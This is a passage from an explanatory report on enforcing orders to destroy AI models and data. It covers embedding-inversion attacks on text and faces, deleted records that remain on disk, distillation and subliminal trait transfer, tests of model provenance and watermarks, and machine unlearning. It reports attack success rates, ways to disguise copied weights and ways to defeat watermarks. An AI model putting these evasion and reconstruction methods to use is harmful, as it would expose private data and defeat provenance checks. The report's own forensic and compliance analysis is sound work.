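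Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to two commercial models and compared them with GTR-base, an older open model. They tested 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
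|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023, because the texts and settings were different. The health prompts may have been easier to reconstruct because many use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often their networks could guess a text without its embedding. Training the attack on each commercial model took about 60 hours on five graphics processors, which is within reach of a small company.

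Chakraborttii and colleagues did run such a check, feeding 200 lists of random numbers into vec2text. A person's name appeared in 42% of the resulting texts, but none of the names matched a surname in their test records. From the deleted embeddings of 1,000 invented patient records, they recovered the correct surname in 49.9% of cases and the diagnosis in 28%, but never a date of birth or record number. They also recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from the embeddings of 98 biographies of living people.

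The attack recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until it was retrained on medical text, and even then the reconstructions were only partial. The lineage record should therefore describe the text each index was built from. Short, formulaic records that contain names deserve attention first. However, a poor result from today's general-purpose attack is weak evidence that an index is safe to keep.

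### Reconstructing faces

In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a system to generate a face from an embedding, even if the attacker doesn't know which model produced the embedding. They used 70,000 photos for training and 13,233 others for testing. They counted a reconstruction as successful if face-recognition software accepted it as the person in the original photo, at a threshold where the software would wrongly accept 1% of strangers.

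The success rate ranged from 92% to almost 100% for the five embedding models used in training, and from 35% to 47% for six models not used in training. Earlier methods succeeded about 1% of the time on those six, no better than chance. Rates were lower against a different photo of the same person, which is the test an intruder would have to pass to fool a second company's system. They were 61% to 76% for the models used in training and 19% to 21% for the others. A threshold of 1% is also lenient for a security system.

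The risk depends on what the embedding model was for. Face-recognition models learn to tell people apart, whereas general image models such as CLIP and DINO learn to represent whole scenes. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the general models largely resisted face reconstruction. The researchers work for Persona, an identity-verification company with a commercial interest in such models.

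*Ghost Vectors* also used CLIP and reported a 99% identification rate, but its task was far easier than the one George and colleagues attempted. It involved choosing among 158 known people, while they tried to verify people the attacker had not trained on, at a false-match rate of about one in 10,000. A company could therefore deal with its face-recognition embeddings first, but should still list the general ones.

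### What happens to an index when its model is gone

The company can still compare a deleted model's embeddings with each other to find duplicates, group pictures by person, or list the stored faces most similar to another stored face. To search for a new face, it would need a compatible model to compute that face's embedding.

Embeddings made by one model usually can't be used with another. Google warns that the embeddings from two successive Gemini embedding models are incompatible, so customers who upgrade must re-embed all their data.

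An adapter can make a new model partly compatible with an old index by converting the new model's embeddings into the old format. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes how to fit one using items that both models have embedded. A company that kept the original documents could fit an adapter even after deleting the old model, because the index already contains the old embeddings. But the results are often poor. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one typical upgrade, a simple adapter achieved 46.8% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top ten results), and the best of five types achieved 64%.

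That would be a bad search service, but someone looking for one person might tolerate it. When the two formats differ only by a rotation, as when a company scrambles its embeddings to protect them, very few pairs are enough. In *SHARD* (2026), with 50 known pairs, the right document ranked in the top ten for 92.5% of searches among 10,000 documents.

#### Attacks without the original model

Deleting the embedding model makes it harder to reconstruct texts from their embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares published attacks on text embeddings and finds that they all need either access to the model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by translating the embeddings into the format of a model the attacker does have. This relies on different models arranging similar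 texts in similar patterns. An existing reconstruction method then extracted some information from up to 80% of 50 corporate emails, as judged by another AI model. The reconstructed texts were imperfect, but some revealed names, dates and financial details.

The translation needs a large collection of embeddings. In one test, it matched 92% of texts correctly after training on a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% after 50,000, and 1% after 10,000. Deleting the model therefore protects a small index better than a large one.

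#### Replacing a lawful index

A company may also have to destroy a model that it used to index documents it is entitled to keep. Zhao and colleagues conclude that completely replacing such an index always requires embedding every document again, which takes days of processor time for hundreds of millions of documents. A 90-day deadline like Everalbum's leaves enough time for this if the company still has the documents. If it kept only the embeddings, it must collect the documents again or lose the index.

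### Derived datasets that can train a replacement

A dataset made by a model can preserve what the model learned after both the weights and the original data are gone. The next model can learn from it in at least three ways:

- **Machine labels.** A face-recognition model sorts a million licensed photos by person. The photos are lawful, but a new model trained on that sorting learns distinctions that the old model acquired from unlawful photos, including its mistakes.
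- **Preference data.** Developers often train a chatbot on pairs of answers, with a mark showing which is better. If the old model wrote the answers or chose between them, training on the pairs moves the new chatbot towards the old model's style and judgements.
- **Synthetic data.** A model generates text or images, and engineers use them in place of the originals.

In *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), Achille, Kearns and colleagues at Amazon tested how much information from real images is kept in synthetic ones. They generated flower pictures with a model trained on real ones and checked that the results weren't close copies. A classifier trained only on the synthetic pictures identified flowers with 52% accuracy, compared with 96% for one trained on the originals.

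They described the loss as catastrophic but expected the technique to improve. They also presented it as a "clean room", a way to benefit from a dataset without copying its protected elements. The same technique could be a loophole in a destruction order, because the synthetic pictures contained none of the original photos but still taught the classifier much of what it needed.

To decide whether a dataset belongs on the graph, the company can ask whether its contents would be different if the company had never had the unlawful data. Human labels on licensed photos would be the same, so they can stay off the graph. Labels produced by the disputed model would probably be different. The company can often delete those labels and keep the photos, but only if it recorded which labels came from the model.

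### Where an inventory goes wrong

The backward search should include places that a company's official records often miss.

| Place | How copies get there | Signs of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vector databases | The delete command hides a record without erasing it | The folder is no smaller after a large deletion |
| Backups | Automatic copies predate the deletion | Snapshots from before the deletion date |
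| Customer exports | Customers download embeddings or labels | Large downloads in access logs; contracts that promise data export |
| Notebooks | Engineers save results in the documents where they try out code | Large unregistered files; training jobs with no recorded output |
| Vendors | Labelling firms and cloud hosts receive working copies | Invoices or transfer logs with no matching entry |

Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 embeddings in ChromaDB, a common vector database, and then deleted 500 of them. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the database folder was the same size and the researchers could still read all 500 from the disk. In another database, Weaviate, the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after a deletion. Rebuilding an index can remove the leftover records from the working copy, but an earlier backup still contains them.

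An unlabelled file of numbers is harder to identify. The length of each list can't prove which model produced it, since two of OpenAI's embedding models both produce lists of 1,536 numbers. A better test is to run some known photos through the disputed model and look for the same embeddings in the file. A similarity close to 1 almost certainly identifies the model. Jha and colleagues found that embeddings of the same text had an average similarity near zero when the models were unrelated, but as high as 0.68 when they were built on the same base network. An intermediate similarity may therefore mean that the file came from a related model, fine-tuned from the same base.

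If nothing matches, the company should repeat the test with every other embedding model it has used, because an order may cover embeddings of the unlawful photos whichever model produced them. The company must run these tests before it destroys the disputed model, so it should withdraw the model immediately but keep one secure copy until the inventory is complete.

### A worked inventory

Doorlight, an invented company, sells face recognition for office doors. It obtained 2.4 million photos from an app whose users had not agreed to the transfer, and used them to train a face-recognition model and an image generator. The generator produced extra faces for training. An order requires Doorlight to delete the photos, any face embeddings derived from them, and any models developed in whole or in part using them.

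Doorlight's register lists one copy of each item. A search of backups, notebooks, invoices and access logs finds 15 more.

| Item | Number | Registered copies | Further copies found | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source photos | 2,400,000 | 1 | 2: a backup and a labelling firm | Yes |
| Cropped faces | 1,500,000 | 1 | 1: the labelling firm | Yes, as photos |
| Labels for the cropped faces | 1,500,000 | 1 | 1: the labelling firm | Unclear |
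| Evaluation set | 20,000 of the cropped faces | 1 | 1: a notebook | Yes, as photos |
| Checkpoints of both models | 16 | 1 | 1: a backup | Yes |
| Embeddings of the cropped faces | 1,500,000 | 1 | 3: two backups and a notebook | Yes |
| Embeddings of customers' employees | 90,000 | 1 | 5: exports to customers | No |
| Machine labels on licensed photos | 600,000 | 1 | 0 | Unclear |
| Synthetic faces | 300,000 | 1 | 1: a notebook | Unclear |

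The order clearly covers 13 of the 24 copies, but the register listed only five of those. If Doorlight's chief executive had relied on the register, the company could have sworn to a complete deletion while eight of the 13 remained. Doorlight found the labelling firm through an invoice and identified the embeddings in the notebook by running 200 of the cropped faces through the model again.

Another five copies, which hold the two sets of labels and the synthetic faces, are in doubt. Doorlight should ask the regulator about them before the deadline, because together they could help Doorlight train a replacement. The drafter could have avoided the question by covering labels, test sets and synthetic data derived from the photos "or from any model trained on them".

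That wording would also cover the 90,000 embeddings of customers' employees, so the order would need to give Doorlight time to replace them. Doorlight still has the enrolment photos of 60,000 employees and can embed those again with a lawful model. The other 30,000 will have to be photographed again. Until then, they will need another way to open their doors, such as a key card.

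## Finding fine-tuned, distilled and publicly released copies

Doorlight's inventory covered the checkpoints on its servers, in its backups and in its engineers' notebooks. But an engineer or customer might have turned one of those checkpoints into a different model, with a new name and a different file size. How hard that model is to find depends on how they made it.

| Kind of copy | How somebody makes it | What it keeps from the source model |
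|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Copies the files | Everything |
| Compressed version | Rounds the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) or removes some of them (pruning) | Most of its abilities, if the compression is mild |
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new data | Most of its weights, slightly altered |
| Merge | Averages or otherwise combines the weights of several models, usually ones with a common ancestor | A share of each model's weights |
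| Distilled student | Trains another model on the source's outputs | None of its weights, but some of its skills and habits |

Many engineers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 (the rank sets its size) has only 65,536. An adapter is easy to overlook in an inventory because it is so small, and it does nothing without its base model. If the company used the unlawful data to train only the adapter, it can keep the base and delete the adapter, along with any copy of the model that includes it. If the company used the data to train the base, deleting the base disables the adapter only until somebody finds another copy of the base.

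### How a student learns from its teacher

Suppose a company trained a teacher on unlawfully obtained medical records. It now asks the teacher to complete the sentence "The rash is most likely…" and trains a student to give each possible word the same probability as the teacher does. The student's loss for this sentence is:

loss = sum over all words of T × ln(T ÷ S)

T is the teacher's probability for a word and S is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely. With three possible words, it might fall like this:

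| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| eczema | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| psoriasis | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| ringworm | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss | | 0.184 | 0.023 |

The first loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.184. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss, as it would with any other error.

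A commercial chatbot usually returns only text, without the probabilities, but the student can train on that text. Over many answers, about 70% will say "eczema", and the student will move towards the same probabilities.

The student has now learned from the medical records without being trained on them directly. It has not necessarily learned anything about a particular patient, unless the teacher repeated that patient's details in an answer. If the company destroyed the teacher but kept the student, it might stop exposing private records, but it would still have much of the skill it gained from them.

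### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a teacher model that favoured one animal generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to favour the same animal.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on openly released models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, then had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers or chess moves. They filtered the results, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. They also trained a control model on sequences from a model without the instruction.

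In one of the largest effects, a student model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers when its teacher favored him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on sequences from teachers that favored those animals. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

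Inspecting the dataset would not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers generated by the model that favored pandas from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

#### Why the two models usually need the same base

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. Fine-tuning a student on numbers the teacher then generates shifts the student in nearly the same direction, and when the researchers reversed the student's shift, more than half of the trait disappeared. The direction for "cats" differs between unrelated models, so numbers that pass the trait from one Qwen model to another don't pass it to a model with a different base. In tests, shifting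 the OLMo model in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

The condition has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a finding by Draganov and colleagues that traits can pass between different base models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it peaked at an intermediate adapter size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. These results may not apply to the OpenAI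 models in Cloud's original experiments, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

A model can also pass on a trait by ranking another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model ranked a student model's own attempts, and the student sometimes acquired the judge's trait from the rankings alone.

These experiments show that a company cannot tell just by reading a derived dataset whether it will pass on a model's preferences. The lineage record should therefore name every model that wrote, labelled or scored training data. This matters most inside one company, where the teacher and student are likely to share a base model. Because the experiments transferred only preferences, they do not show that a student can inherit memorised patients' records or passages from novels through data that does not visibly contain them.

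### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the owner of a suspect model denies copying, a lineage record is no help, and an investigator has to test the model itself.

#### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a network contains thousands of units. Their order is arbitrary, but further training seldom changes it, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the order matches. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. The chance of a perfect match is then 1 in 120 with only five units, and practically zero with thousands.

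The method correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

Someone hiding a copy can shuffle the units without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first puts the units back in order. It gave clear results for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. It could also show which layers Meta had reused from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in a smaller model.

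Other methods reduce each model to a compact "fingerprint". *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) found that statistics of the attention weights, which control how a model relates words to each other, barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested heavy pruning, a harder case, and found that two fingerprints based on weights failed but one based on how the model distributes its attention still worked.

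A high similarity score can mislead a court that doesn't know how high unrelated models score. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of seven models with no common ancestor. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier method had treated anything above 0.5 as a sign of a relationship. One small Qwen model was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674). An expert who reports a score of 0.7 should also report the scores of comparable unrelated models.

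#### Comparing the answers

If the suspect model is available only as a chatbot, an investigator can still compare its answers with those of its alleged parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the start of many random texts and count how often they choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 610 of 1,000 prompts, but with each control on at most 420, it probably descends from that parent.

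In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the accusations were correct, and the method found 80–90% of the derived models. A larger share of accusations would be wrong if an investigator screened thousands of models and only a few were derived. The tested models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and their makers had not tried to disguise them. The test is good enough to decide whose weights to inspect, but a destruction order should require stronger evidence.

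A developer that knows the order of its model's training data can test more rigorously whether another model descends from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes the method. A company that must delete its training data may also delete the record of that order, and with it this means of finding copies. The method can work with part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so a deletion order could let the company keep that part.

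#### Why distillation is harder to prove

A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent, so their test would not flag it as a copy. The investigator has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's behaviour, which is hard because models trained on similar text already behave alike.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself, measuring how well each version predicts a possible teacher's answers. Suppose the suspect's average error on teacher A's answers fell from 1.20 to 0.90 between versions, while its error on teacher B's fell from 1.10 to 1.02. The larger improvement on A's answers, 0.30 compared with 0.08, points to A as the teacher. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in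 detecting distillation.

The method almost always picked the right teacher when the researchers specified that one of the candidates was the teacher. It was less accurate at deciding whether the teacher was among the candidates at all. It was right in 63 of 76 cases (83%) when the researchers had calibrated the test on other students of the same teachers, and in 46 (61%) when the teacher was unfamiliar. In 19 cases where the researchers had removed the real teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher five times.

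Hidden reasoning also makes the teacher model harder to identify. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its step-by-step reasoning, the method never identified it as the teacher. Many commercial developers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

#### Watermarks

A developer can make distilled copies easier to find by watermarking its model's text in advance. A language model normally draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. A watermark replaces the random draw with one computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. The text still reads normally, but a student model trained on it learns a faint pattern that someone with the key can detect.

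*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested 1,200 student models distilled from a watermarked teacher. The test was set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 models not distilled from that teacher. It detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

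Those students had trained entirely on watermarked answers. When watermarked answers made up 10% or less of the training data, the test did no better than chance. Further fine-tuning on clean reasoning text also hid the pattern from anyone who could see only the student's answers, though a different test that used the weights and the original training answers still found it in most cases. The investigator must also question the student on the subject it learned from the teacher, because students that had learned mathematics showed almost no trace of the watermark in conversation.

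| Test | What the investigator needs | Reported result | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Distillation, which need not reuse any weights |
| Next-token comparison (Nikolić and colleagues) | Access to both models and to unrelated ones | 90–95% of accusations correct; 80–90% of derived models found | Heavy fine-tuning or deliberate disguise |
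| Comparison with an earlier version (Rawat and colleagues) | The suspect's token probabilities, an earlier version and the teacher's answers | 83% correct with familiar teachers, 61% with an unfamiliar one | Hidden reasoning |
| Watermark (Chang and colleagues) | The secret key, the teacher and the suspect's answers | 45–79% of students found, with one false accusation in 1,000 | A small share of marked text, or further fine-tuning |

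A watermark helps only if the developer added it before the distillation. Anthropic, for example, has watermarked text only from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. For older models, business records may be better evidence than any of these tests. The teacher model's owner can search its logs for accounts that sent huge numbers of systematic questions, and a court can demand the suspect's training scripts and invoices.

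### Whether an order covers the student

The FTC's usual clause covers models "developed in whole or in part using" the unlawful data. The student model in the medical example was not trained on any of the records, so whether the clause covers it depends on how broadly "using" is interpreted.

The broad reading is stronger when a company distils its own model. The clause does not use the words "trained on", and the company used the records indirectly to develop the student, because it built the teacher with the records and the student with the teacher. Under the narrow reading, the company could distil the teacher the day before the deadline, delete the teacher and keep much of its skill in the student.

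But the broad reading has no obvious limit. Chatbot text is now all over the web, so a developer that trains on web pages may unknowingly use a little of an affected model's output. Wilf-Townsend's objection to "no bad bytes" would then apply to models several steps removed from the bad bytes. American courts also generally interpret an unclear order in favour of the party accused of violating it. No FTC case has produced a ruling on the question.

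A drafter can avoid the argument by expressly covering any model that the company initialised from an affected model, merged with it, or deliberately trained on its outputs, labels or scores. The word "deliberately" would exclude models whose only link to the affected model is stray chatbot text in their web training data.

In a copyright case, it might not matter which model the student was distilled from. If the court orders the teacher destroyed because its weights contain a copy of a novel, as the Munich court's reasoning would allow, the claimant would have to show that the student's weights contain the novel too. The order probably would not cover a student that learned only to summarise legal documents, even if its teacher could reproduce the whole book.

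#### When another company has the student

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of generative AI into eight stages and notes that one company may train a base model and another fine-tune it. Distillation requires even less connection between the companies, because the second needs only an account with the first.

The Cambridge Analytica order did not bind independent outsiders, and that limit matters here too. If the medical company gave its student model to a friendly firm to avoid deleting it, an order could bind that firm, provided it knew of the order. The order would not normally bind an independent customer that had distilled the model a year earlier.

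A regulator could bring a separate case against the customer, but it would need evidence that the customer itself broke the law. Buying answers through an ordinary account is unlikely to be enough. A copyright owner would have an easier case if the student model reproduced the work, because American law does not require proof that a copier knew it was infringing.

The original order could still require the company to notify customers, as Rite Aid had to notify recipients of its photos, and to enforce any contract term that forbids distillation or requires customers to delete derived models. A company that wants this option would need to include such a term in its contracts before a dispute arises.

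### The distillation dispute of 2026

The number of student models outside a developer's control may be very large. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They said the companies had evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

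The advisory's dates are hard to reconcile with its list of models. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these two for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which was released in early 2025.

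The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers also use. The newspaper complained that the agencies had published no evidence.

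Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

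The dispute is about American companies' rights in their models, not the rights of people whose data went into them, but it shows how little an order to destroy a teacher model might achieve abroad. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2. If that is true and an American court ordered OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, Moonshot would still have Kimi-K2, and so would everyone who had downloaded its openly released weights. They would not have all of GPT-4o's abilities, because distillation passes on only some of them.

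### Models released to the public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it may not know who has them. In April 2024 Microsoft released WizardLM-2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then quickly deleted it because the company had not tested it for toxic output. By then others had downloaded and reshared the model, according to Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*.

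Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model and does not let the developer withdraw that permission. People could therefore share the model after Microsoft deleted it without infringing Microsoft's rights.

Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that a developer could revoke in good faith, for instance after discovering a dangerous defect. The developer could also require everyone to move to a safer version. In their example, users would have 30 days to comply and would have to pass the notice on to anyone they had supplied with the model.

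Even if a developer can revoke a model's licence, doing so only withdraws permission to use the model and does not delete anyone's copy. The developer would still have to find each user, many of whom downloaded the model anonymously, and then persuade or sue them. Established companies would be the most likely to comply, because they check their licences and have a reputation to protect, and people who want the model for something harmful would be the least likely.

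The developer also cannot license away somebody else's rights. If openly released weights contain an infringing copy of a novel, the novelist could sue people who download or share the weights, even if the developer's licence is irrevocable. The novelist may therefore have more legal power over the remaining copies than the developer has, but would have just as much trouble finding them.

An order against a developer of open weights should still require it to take down its own copies and ask hosting sites to remove the rest. The developer can give each site a cryptographic hash for every file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The site can then find exact copies, even renamed ones. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this search will miss compressed and fine-tuned versions. The site could look for those by comparing weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, but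 neither method can find a copy that nobody has uploaded.

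## Removing the influence of data while keeping the model

A company that has found every copy of a disputed model may still hope to keep it by trying to remove the influence of the disputed data, which engineers call machine unlearning. The hypothetical company with 9 million unlawful photographs would much rather do this than destroy a general model worth $5 billion. Suno has a similar reason to try to remove the six songs from its weights.

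The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined in terms of probability. Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Let D be the lawful data and D′ the same data plus the unlawful source. Unlearning is exact if, for every possible model M:

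P(M after training on D′ and removing the source) = P(M after training on D)

Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model similar to one that was never trained on the data, and engineers usually judge the similarity by the model's answers.

Confirming exact unlearning requires evidence about the process that produced the model, because the weights alone can't prove it. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and runs on different data could in principle produce the same weights.

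### Retraining without the data

The surest method is to delete the photographs from the training set and retrain the model from random weights. Nothing in the new weights can then come from the photographs, as long as the company removed every copy and did not use the old model to write, label or select the new training data. As evidence, the company can provide a list of the new training data and the scripts and logs of the run. It must still destroy the old weights.

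In the example, retraining costs $200 million. Customers may also have to adapt their products. Achille and colleagues point out that even a model retrained on the same data can behave differently enough to disrupt software built on the old one.

Finding the data to leave out is easy if it came from one recorded source and hard if it is scattered across the web. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took on the harder case when they tried to train language models without any text about biology relevant to weapons. A program flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, and a small classifier could then review the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training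 set.

The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights each, were no worse at unrelated tasks. But many of the discarded documents were probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier was strict enough to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Retraining is also too slow for individual requests. California gives a business 45 days to answer a request to delete personal data, and the business can extend this to 90. A developer could collect the requests and leave the data they cover out of its next model, but the current model would stay in service until then.

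### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

If the company saved a checkpoint before the unlawful data entered training, it can return to that checkpoint and continue without the data. This removes the data's influence as completely as full retraining would, but the company repeats only the later part of the run. The company needs records of which data the model had been trained on before the checkpoint.

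How much a developer saves depends on when the data entered training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more specialised material. If a developer had used an unlawful source only in the second stage, it would have to repeat just that stage, or about 9% of the tokens. For a model that cost $200 million to train, repeating it would cost about $18 million.

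However, developers often mix their sources from the start, which leaves the initial random weights as the only clean checkpoint. Every correction to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so the company can't simply subtract the corrections that the photographs caused.

Bourtoule and colleagues propose adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each new slice. The company trains the model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. Later stages use more data and take longer, so restarting from halfway through the slices still means repeating 75% of the work. If the company has to delete one item from a random slice, it must repeat about two thirds of the training on average, even with very many slices. Slicing therefore makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast, unless the company puts the data it is most likely to lose in the last slice.

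### Training in separable parts

Bourtoule and colleagues combine slicing with sharding in SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The company divides its data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange information, and they answer questions by majority vote. To remove a photograph, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This is exact unlearning, and the company's evidence for it is a record of which items went into which shard.

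The advantage shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. A randomly placed deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of shards that at least one deletion touches is therefore:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Deletions (K) | Share of 20 shards touched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

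In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. It did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, where it processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of pictures whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model had seen too few examples of each category. In a similar test with ten shards, starting every model from a network already trained on public data reduced the accuracy loss to less than one percentage point, but SISA can't remove data from that shared network.

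Random sharding would not help the company with 9 million unlawful photographs, because the photographs would end up in every shard. If the company had kept them all in one shard, it could drop that shard's model with little effort, as Achille and colleagues note. But they warn that a model trained on a single source may be too narrow to be useful.

#### Separate modules in a language model

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by training a language model on public text and then giving each of seven other sources, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, its own module. Each module began as a copy of part of the public model and trained alongside it while the public weights stayed fixed, so the module learned to work with them. A component called a router then chose which modules to use for each token.

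The developer can remove the influence of the news articles by deleting the news module and its router entry, with no further training. The largest version of the model had 37 billion weights. Adding the modules improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tests, so a developer forced to delete one could lose a noticeable part of the model's ability. Deletion is also guaranteed to remove only the influence of the data in that module. Shi and colleagues took news out of the public text before training, and if a developer skipped this step, some articles would still influence the shared weights.

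Shilov and colleagues tried to separate a topic instead of a source. They let articles labelled as biology change only a small reserved set of weights during training, then set those weights to zero. Articles with uncertain labels could change any weight, so the method is not exact. It needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability, and the researchers tested it only on small models, with up to 254 million weights. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports worse results with a similar technique aimed at repeated passages. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the reserved weights were removed, and removing them did more damage the longer training had lasted. A memorised passage may therefore be harder to isolate than a topic.

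All these designs require a decision before training. A developer can't convert a finished model into separable parts afterwards.

#### Averages and added noise

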